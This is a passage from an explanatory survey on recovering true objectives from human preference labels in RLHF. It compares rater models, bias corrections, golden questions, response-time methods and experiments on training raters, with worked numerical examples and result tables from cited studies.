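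Their own measure first removes every difference that can't affect the ranking of behaviours, such as an added constant. It then scales both reward functions to the same size and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rankings agree completely, and 1 for the swapped pair. They conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors by this measure. They also point out that, contrary to Hong and colleagues' assumption, more than one reward function usually fits the data equally well, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds.

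The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If a rater picks the first answer 50.1% of the time, and a slight bias towards the second brings this down to 49.9%, the inferred order reverses. This is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale but a trivial one on Hong and colleagues'. If the rater is almost indifferent, showing them the less preferred answer does almost no harm. But the rater may only seem indifferent because the difference is hard to see, as with an error deep inside a proof, and then the mistake could be serious. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the practical problem as working out how much misspecification researchers must remove before they can trust the inferred reward.

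### Getting the type of bias right

*Human irrationality* suggests that an approximate account of a bias may be enough. Its simulated people had biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. The researchers scored each inference by −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality sometimes gave the robot a worse score than ignoring the person's behaviour would have. With four equally likely reward functions, a robot that learns nothing scores −ln 0.25, or 1.39, while one that wrongly lowers the true function's probability to 1% scores 4.6.

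Assuming the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, often recovered the objective more accurately than assuming Boltzmann rationality. For short-sighted people, assuming even the wrong form of short-sightedness helped. If the same holds for raters, a rough correction for a known shortcut would be better than none. But developers would first have to know that the raters' behavior is a shortcut rather than a preference, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that they can't learn this from choices alone.

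When the robot knew the bias exactly, some biases made the person's behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would have. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, the robot watched drivers who planned three, five or seven steps ahead. Its scores were 0.69, 0.82 and 1.38 respectively, where lower is better. It learned almost nothing from the drivers who planned furthest because they merged between two cars whatever their reward function. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preference. All of these people were simulated, and the researchers note that an experiment with real people would first need a way to find out what those people wanted.

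### Judging behaviour by its regret

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* collected preferences from people who had been told the objective, so its data include both real preference labels and the true reward function behind them, a combination that is rare in this literature. Participants learned to steer a delivery van around a grid where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each step on an ordinary road cost $1. They then compared short segments of driving.

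They compared two rater models. The standard one applies the Bradley–Terry formula to *partial return*, the total reward within a segment. The new one applies it to *regret*, which measures how far the driving falls short of the best possible:

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that the van could still earn from a given square. (This version applies when actions have certain outcomes.) The probability of preferring the first segment is σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

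Suppose the van is four steps from the destination. The payment for arriving is the same for both segments, so we can ignore it. The first segment takes the van two steps closer, and the second takes it two steps further away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first segment has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the second has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

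After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted held-out preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. When the researchers learned reward functions from about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model also produced near-perfect driving routes more often than partial return did. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced near-perfect routes, although the regret model's were nearly always slightly better.

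Here a more accurate rater model did give a more accurate objective. It better described how people use their objective to judge a segment, and it added nothing to the reward function that could encode a shortcut. The regret model also has a theoretical advantage. Given unlimited preferences that follow this model, the best behaviour under the fitted reward function is always best under the true objective too, even if people make no errors. This can fail under partial return. For example, adding 2 to the reward of every step changes a reward of −1 to +1, so the van would do best to avoid its destination for as long as possible, but no comparison between segments of equal length would change.

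This particular gain doesn't extend to ordinary preference labels. The regret model becomes the partial-return model when two segments start in the same place, have deterministic outcomes and run to the end of the task, because V(start) cancels and V(end) is zero. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions. The models could still differ on a turn in the middle of a conversation, such as a clarifying question that achieves little by itself but makes a better answer possible later.

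### Prediction error and estimation error

Developers can greatly improve what they infer while improving their predictions only slightly. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study how people combine scores for separate criteria into an overall rating. Researchers usually assume a weighted sum, but Kitch and Shah assume only that raising the score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. They use held-out data to decide how closely the fitted model should follow a weighted sum.

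If f is the average overall rating for given criterion scores and f̂ is the estimate of it, then

expected prediction error = estimation error + noise,

where estimation error is the average squared difference between f̂ and f. Noise is the variation among people who gave the same criterion scores, and no model based on those scores can remove it. Kitch and Shah estimate the noise as the lowest error that any function obeying their assumption could achieve on the test data. They call the remaining error *reducible*. The table shows results for hotel ratings on Tripadvisor.

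| Reviews | Prediction error, weighted sum | Prediction error, new method | Reducible error, weighted sum | Reducible error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2019 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Business | 0.209 | 0.192 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Couples | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Family | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.011 |

The new method reduced prediction error by 8% to 12% and reducible error by 54% to 69%. For all reviews from 2019, both errors fell by 0.028. That reduction looks small compared with the prediction error of 0.245 because about 0.204 of that error is noise, which the method can't reduce.

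The weighted sum can also mislead people who read its weights as priorities. Kitch and Shah prove that when some combinations of scores are rarer than others, the criterion with the larger weight may matter less. More data doesn't correct this kind of misfit. In a simulation where the overall rating depended on the lowest-scoring criterion, the weighted sum's estimation error was about 1.2 times the new method's with 50 ratings and more than 13 times with 1,000.

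Prediction and estimation improve or worsen together in this work because f is defined as the average rating people give, which includes the effect of any shortcut that raters share. For the accuracy-and-length rater, adding length to a model based on accuracy alone lowers the average loss by only 15% but removes all of the reducible loss. By Kitch and Shah's measure, this is a complete success even if length is only a shortcut.

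### People who are still learning

Most of these results treat a person's behaviour as fixed, but raters may improve at the task as they go. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from someone who starts out unsure of their own reward function, and find that it depends on how that person learns.

A *no-regret* learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. An observer can find the learner's favourite action by assuming it is the last one they took. In general, the observer can't learn more than this, because someone who always picks the first option may like only that option or like all of them equally, and has no regret in either case.

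A *Boltzmann learner* chooses noisily according to a current estimate of the reward, and that estimate converges on the truth. Because this person also picks worse options now and then, an observer can infer how much worse they are by counting how often the person has chosen each option and converting the shares into rewards with the Boltzmann formula. Suppose two options differ in reward by 1 and the learner's β is 1, so that an experienced chooser picks the better one 73% of the time. If the first 20 choices are coin flips, the inferred gap is about 0.78 after 100 choices and 0.98 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error goes to zero if the person learns fast enough and no option is chosen too rarely. Their upper bound on the error grows as the least common option becomes rarer, much as Hong and colleagues' bound grows when c is small.

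The work is purely theoretical and assumes that the observer knows β. For preference labels, the more important assumption is that people converge on the true reward. Practice might teach raters to apply a guideline correctly, but it might equally teach them to use length as a shortcut, which would make their later labels more consistent but further from the objective.

### Conditions for preference labels

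Together these results suggest five conditions under which a more accurate rater model should give a more accurate objective.

| Condition | Do preference labels meet it? |
|---|---|
| Only one reward function fits, apart from harmless changes | Sometimes. It requires enough variety in the pairs, and a neural network can fit the same labels in many ways |
| Choices respond noticeably to changes in reward | On fairly close pairs that differ in the relevant features. Obvious pairs say little about the size of a gap |
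| The model is accurate at the true reward | Unknown. Held-out labels test it only at the fitted reward |
| The remaining errors leave the better answer ahead on each pair, with the same noise level throughout | Not where a shortcut outweighs quality, or where some prompts are harder to judge |
| Raters' behaviour is stable or converges on the objective | Unknown. Repeated labels can show that it is stable but not what it has settled on |

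Developers can check the first two conditions using the pairs and the fitted model, and they can detect some differences in noise between prompts. The other checks require knowing which answer is actually better. In the van experiment, the designers could make these checks because they had set the reward. In Milli and Dragan's study, the pedagogic robot failed one of them even though it predicted teachers' steps better.

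## What further data or changes to the task make the objective recoverable?

Developers can find out which answer in some pairs is better without ordinary raters, for example by having a doctor check a dose or by running a piece of code. These checks provide information that no number of ordinary labels would supply. Developers can also record how long raters took, or ask them what they thought an answer said, which of three answers is best, or how other raters will vote. All of these additions reveal more of the objective only under some assumption about raters, and several of those assumptions are normative ones that no data could confirm.

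### Questions with known answers

Survey researchers have long used *golden questions*, whose right answers they already know, to find out who is paying attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to preference labels. One of its models uses Cai and Li's attentiveness formula, but developers choose pairs for which they know p, the chance that a fully attentive rater picks the better answer. If p is 0.95, such a rater should get about 19 of 20 golden questions right on average, and one with an attentiveness of 0.5 should get 14.5. If p is 0.6, the expected scores are 12 and 11, which are too close to tell the two raters apart. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend questions with highly certain answers. The questions should also look like ordinary ones, presumably because raters who recognise a test can take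 care over that question alone. In experiments on the recruitment site Prolific, such golden questions revealed raters' behaviour better than traditional attention checks did.

Companies can also pay a bonus to raters who pass, but raters may then adjust their effort to the test. In ordinary statistical testing, the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially with the number of questions, n. When raters respond strategically, Liu and colleagues find that inefficiency falls only at a rate of 1/√(n log n), so going from 100 golden questions to 400 reduces it by a little more than half.

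Golden questions can also reveal a shortcut that raters share, if developers choose the questions for that purpose. The rater in the earlier example picks the first answer with probability σ(2a + l), where a and l are its advantages in accuracy and length. The rater's actual objective is 2a + wl, where w is unknown but between 0 and 1. If experts prefer the second answer in the earlier pair with a = −0.4 and l = 1, w is below 0.8. If they prefer the first answer in a pair with a = −0.1 and l = 1, w is above 0.2. A few more such judgments would determine w quite closely, as long as the experts apply the intended objective rather than the same shortcut.

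The advice to choose highly certain questions works against this. When a is 0.4, this rater picks the more accurate answer 86% of the time if it is also longer, but only 45% of the time if it is shorter. So a reward function fitted to the rater's labels will be most certain about pairs in which the more accurate answer is also longer. Liu and colleagues used a reward function to select their golden questions. If developers select golden questions only by the reward function's certainty, someone who always picks the longer answer could get every question right.

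### Features declared irrelevant

Developers can instead decide in advance that some feature of the task has nothing to do with quality. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, do this in FactorBT, one of the reliability models compared earlier. A rater follows the reward with probability m and otherwise responds to irrelevant features:

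P(first chosen) = m σ(r₁ − r₂) + (1 − m) σ(b · x).

Here x records the features, such as 1 if the first answer is on the left of the screen and −1 if it is on the right, and b is the rater's reaction to them. Each rater has their own m and b. If a rater has an m of 0.7 and a b of 2, and an answer's reward is 1 lower than its rival's, the rater picks that answer 45% of the time when it is on the left and 22% when it is on the right. Crowd-BT would treat someone who always picks the left answer as choosing at random, and would learn nothing from their labels. FactorBT can still use the labels of people who favour the left only some of the time.

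Bugakova and colleagues at the search company Yandex tested FactorBT on comparisons of search results where they knew which side should win. In one test, workers from Yandex's own platform, who tended to favour its pages, compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth. When the researchers added simulated workers who always chose the left side, only FactorBT and the plain Bradley–Terry model kept ranking Google's page higher. In a second test, half the simulated workers always chose the left side and half always chose Yandex. FactorBT still ranked the better results higher, but Crowd-BT looked more stable, although it has no term for either bias.

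In a simulation where FactorBT was exactly the right model, the estimated rewards had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. The estimated reactions to irrelevant features were less accurate, with correlations of about 0.5. (The paper also gives the ranking an accuracy of 51%, which is hardly better than guessing. That is hard to square with a correlation of 0.92, so one of the figures is probably a mistake.)

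We can settle the example of accuracy and length by deciding that length is irrelevant, so the reward may depend only on accuracy, and length goes into x. On the four kinds of pair used earlier (a = ±0.4, l = ±1), FactorBT can then reproduce the rater's choices exactly, and its reward always ranks the more accurate answer first. It can do so with any m between 0.31 and 0.59, so these pairs do not determine the size of the reward gap.

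Adding length to x is not enough if the reward can depend on length too, because an m of 1 and a reward of 2a + l fit the same labels equally well. Screen position doesn't have this problem, because developers can show the same answer on either side. They can't change an answer's length without changing the answer, so they also have to exclude length from the reward, and the labels provide no evidence for doing so.

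### Framing effects

Economists face the same decision when a choice depends on how it is presented. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) consider an internet company that asks to use its customers' data. Suppose 40% of customers allow it when they have to opt in, and 65% when they have to opt out. The default is a *frame*, a feature that affects choices but not preferences.

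Goldin and Reck make four assumptions. The frame doesn't change what people want. Which frame people see is unrelated to who they are, as when researchers assign frames at random. People who would choose the same option under either frame prefer that option. And a frame never pushes anyone away from the option it favors, so nobody shares their data only when the default is not to share.

With these assumptions, the 40% who opt in must prefer sharing and the 35% who opt out must prefer privacy, because both groups chose against the default. The remaining 25% follow the default. Among the consistent customers, 40/75 or 53% prefer sharing, and this estimate requires only one choice from each customer. Among all customers, the share could be anywhere from 40% to 65%, depending on what the other 25% want.

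Researchers can narrow that range by adjusting for known differences between consistent and inconsistent people. They can also vary something, such as time pressure, that makes people more susceptible to the frame without changing their preferences. In data on pension plans, Goldin and Reck found that a sizable majority of consistent employees preferred to enrol. But employees' sensitivity to the default was related to their preferences, so the consistent employees were not representative of all employees.

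The order of two answers on a screen is a natural frame for preference labels. But raters waver, so some choose against the frame by chance, and the method does not allow for this. It also fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. For example, a rater who trusts a confident tone will trust it on either side of the screen, so the method counts that rater as consistent. Developers could vary the tone or length instead, but treating these as frames assumes that they don't matter to the rater, which is often what is in dispute.

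### Lowering β where bias is likely

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model look for biased choices. It estimates the probability D that a known cognitive bias influenced a label. The label's β, which multiplies the gap in reward, is then

β = σ(k(t − D)),

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls. With a t of 0.5 and a k of 10, a label with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.8 gets 0.05.

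D depends on the answer the rater chose. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. Someone who avoids this mistake gets a high β for the same question.

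This weighting can overturn a majority of labels. If three quarters of the labels on a pair are biased, the fitted reward favours the correct answer only when the β of the correct labels is more than three times that of the biased ones. Horter and colleagues tested the method with simulated labels on CogBias, a set of about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before training.

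| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Most of the information behind these large gains came from the judge. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types that the judge usually got wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. With this correction, it identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs. The researchers also chose k and t by how well the result separated correct answers from biased ones. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

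The comparisons were with fixed and random values of β, so they don't show whether varying β works better than training directly on the judge's verdicts. The formula is also a way of weighting labels and not really a model of a rater, because β depends on the chosen answer and so the probabilities of the two possible choices don't have to add up to 1.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's choices may be paternalistic, but reply that they do so only where decades of experiments show people reasoning badly. This defence is fair for the Linda question, which has a right answer. But if the language model classed a preference for longer answers as a bias, it would apply the shortcut model to raters who may simply like detail.

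### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this regularity to relax the assumptions about noise that models of choice normally need. Even if someone chooses x over y 60% of the time, x isn't necessarily better on average, because they might usually find x slightly better but sometimes find y much better.

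| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | x better by 1, chosen in 2 seconds | x better by 1, chosen in 2 seconds |
| 40% of the time | y better by 2, chosen in 1 second | y better by 0.5, chosen in 4 seconds |
| Average advantage of x | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The choices are the same in both cases, but the times differ. Let p be the share of choices that go to x, and let Fx(t) and Fy(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices that take at most t seconds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x is at least as good as y on average if

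(1 − p) · Fy(t) ≤ p · Fx(t) for every t.

The condition is that, within any time limit, x must have been chosen at least as often as y. The first case breaks this condition at one second, when only y has been chosen. The second case meets it throughout. The proof assumes that larger differences produce faster choices, but it makes no assumption about how much faster.

The condition can support the majority's choice or leave the question open, but it can't overturn the majority, because once t is long enough to include every choice, the condition requires p to be at least one half. In the earlier population, 60% of raters gain 1 from answer A and 40% gain 10 from answer B. If preferences of equal strength made all raters equally quick, the fast choices of B would give developers reason not to trust the vote for A, but they wouldn't prove that B is better on average.

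With symmetric noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model, response times also make it possible to rank options nobody compared directly. If people choose z over x slowly and z over y quickly, x is probably closer to z and therefore better than y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues work out which times to compare. If z wins a share p of its comparisons with an option, the time to use for that option is the (1 − p)/p percentile of the times for choosing z. For an 80% share, that is the 25th percentile rather than the average or the median. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) have since used response times to compare groups' preferences in surveys.

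Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, bring the idea to reward functions. Some people read faster than others, so the method only compares times within one rater's labels. It sorts a rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and looks for rewards that make the gaps shrink in the same order. If the fast comparison has a gap of s₁ and the slow one a gap of s₂, the probability of the observed choices and their order is

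e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1).

The formula gives 0.49 for gaps of 2 and 1, and 0.22 for gaps of 1 and 2, so a larger gap for the faster choice fits better. With only one comparison in the list, it is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

In simulations, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. Response times did not help on MultiPref, the dataset of chatbot comparisons that Zhang and colleagues studied. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect this is because raters also had to grade their preference, judge separate qualities and give reasons, which probably obscured how long the choice itself took.

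Sorting the comparisons by how much the four raters agreed improved accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward functions. Sorting by whether raters had called their preference clear or slight improved it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Measuring agreement is expensive because it takes several labels per pair, and raters also agree more when they use the same shortcut.

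Response times also cannot distinguish the value model from the shortcut model if speed depends only on how strongly a rater leans towards an answer, because both models then predict the same times. Distinguishing them would require a further assumption, such as that people use shortcuts faster than they apply their values.

### What the rater believes

A rater may reward the wrong behaviour because they misunderstood what happened. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video the hand seemed to be holding it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting such approval to the behaviour the rater believed they saw. Developers who knew about the illusion would conclude that the evaluators wanted the hand to grasp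 the ball.

In their theory, a rater cares about certain features of behaviour and gives each one a weight. The true value of a behaviour is the weighted sum of its actual features, while the rater's feedback is the same sum over the features they believe it has. The developers know the feedback, the actual features and the believed ones, but not the weights. Feedback then fixes the objective if the following holds for every possible behaviour x:

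actual features of x = the sum over o of c(o) × believed features of o,

where o runs over the things that the rater judged and c(o) can be any numbers. Because values are weighted sums, the true value of x is the sum of c(o) times the feedback on o. If developers know nothing else about the weights, this condition is also necessary.

Lang and Forré give the example of someone evaluating computer code for validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security holes. Suppose the only block with a security hole is valid, and the evaluator misses the hole. Their feedback would be the same whatever they think of security holes, so it is compatible with a reward function that favours such holes. Now suppose there is a second valid block whose hole the evaluator notices. If they score the first block 2 and the second −3, a hole must be worth −5, so the first block's true value is also −3, even if the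 evaluator never notices its hole.

Under this theory, as under every other account of shortcuts, labels alone don't show whether a rater values length or treats it as a sign of accuracy. Suppose the rater in the accuracy-and-length example thinks longer answers are more accurate, and so perceives an accuracy advantage of a + cl instead of a. If they give accuracy a weight of 2 and length a weight of w, their inclination is 2a + (2c + w)l. The labels show only that 2c + w = 1. That fits both a rater with c = ½ and w = 0, who uses length purely as a shortcut, and a rater with c = 0 and w = 1, who values length itself. Developers who know c can work out w, but they have to learn c from something other than these labels.

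One way to estimate c could be to ask raters how accurate each answer is and compare their replies with the facts. This would work only if asking didn't change how raters choose, which is doubtful because Hosking and colleagues found that checking for specific faults changed people's overall scores.

Nobody can specify a person's beliefs precisely, so Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of language models to build a belief model broad enough to include the true one. If the model is too broad, several objectives will fit the feedback again. Lang and Forré do not test their theory on people, and their main results treat feedback as exact numbers, although an appendix covers choices between two options.

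### Varying one feature at a time

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat a prompt and its two answers like a medical treatment, and the rater's label like the outcome. They ask what the label would have been if one feature of an answer had been different. Developers can estimate this from ordinary labels under several assumptions. Raters who see one kind of pair must not differ systematically from raters who see another, every combination of relevant features must have some chance of appearing, and developers must be able to extract those features from the text.

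The second assumption is a problem in practice because good qualities tend to occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They fitted Bradley–Terry models to datasets that differed in how the two qualities were correlated, then tested the models on pairs similar to the training pairs and on pairs where the correlation was negative.

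| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Ordinary held-out labels would hardly have revealed the problem, because accuracy on similar pairs fell by less than two points. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset, so developers who use it should expect this kind of error. The models could still have separated the two qualities with unlimited data, but strong correlations slow this down.

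The first assumption fails when raters write their own prompts. Experts, for example, may both ask more technical questions and like more technical answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, including those added by Siththaranjan and colleagues. When each group had seen only its own kind of prompt, none of their three models reached 55% accuracy on the other kind. Mixing the prompts helped, as did a training method that discouraged the model from using traces of the rater's objective in the text. Developers can use that method only if they know each rater's objective during training, which they usually don't.

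Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that developers control the features of answers instead of collecting whatever pairs arise. To test the effect of length, developers could write a short and a long version of the same answer and show them to randomly chosen raters. This would separate the effect of length from that of thoroughness, if the longer version differs only in length.

Such an experiment measures the effect of length on the label but not the reason for it, so the results of even a perfect experiment would fit both the value model and the shortcut model.

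### Training raters to fit the model

Developers can try to influence raters to follow a given preference model instead of looking for one that already fits them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests three ways of doing this in the delivery-van game described earlier, where participants learn the true reward function before comparing short drives. The researchers tried to get participants to judge drives either by partial return (the reward collected so far) or by regret (the shortfall from the best possible driving).

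In the first experiment, the screen showed each drive's partial return or regret. This isn't possible in real labelling, because it requires knowing the reward function. In the second, the researchers taught people to calculate one of these quantities, gave them practice with feedback, and told them to use it to choose. In the third, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

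The table compares each group with a control group. A reward function counts as better if it more often leads to near-perfect driving.

| Change | Target | People (changed / control) | Did labels fit the target better? | Better reward functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
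| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

In the third row, labels from real people fitted a model better, but the inferred objective got worse. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return. The judgments of reward functions in the last column come from comparing curves without significance tests, and most of the groups were very small.

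Training in regret did not clearly carry over to a new game, perhaps because it was tiring. People in that group found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the researchers reworded the question to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that people would judge drives by the position they led to. The answers moved significantly towards regret instead.

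These interventions aim to change how people express an objective without changing the objective itself. Even in the van game, where the researchers had set the objective, people trained in partial return did not fully accept the rule. When asked how often they agreed that the better path was the one with the higher score so far, they gave an average answer of 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average for the regret rule was 6.3. The labels from people trained in partial return fitted that rule in part because they were following instructions they did not fully agree with.

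For chatbots, the objection is more serious because nobody has set the raters' objective. Partial return and regret don't differ for complete answers, so developers would have to train raters in something else, such as ignoring length. This training only clarifies the instructions if raters are extending the designers' judgment, but if they have authority as representatives of a community, it settles in advance a question they were meant to decide through their labels.

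Suppose the instruction works, and the rater in the example now picks the first answer with probability σ(2a). A reward function based on accuracy alone would fit the new labels perfectly. But raters who value length could follow the instruction just as easily as raters who had used length as a shortcut, so compliance would not show whether a rater values length.
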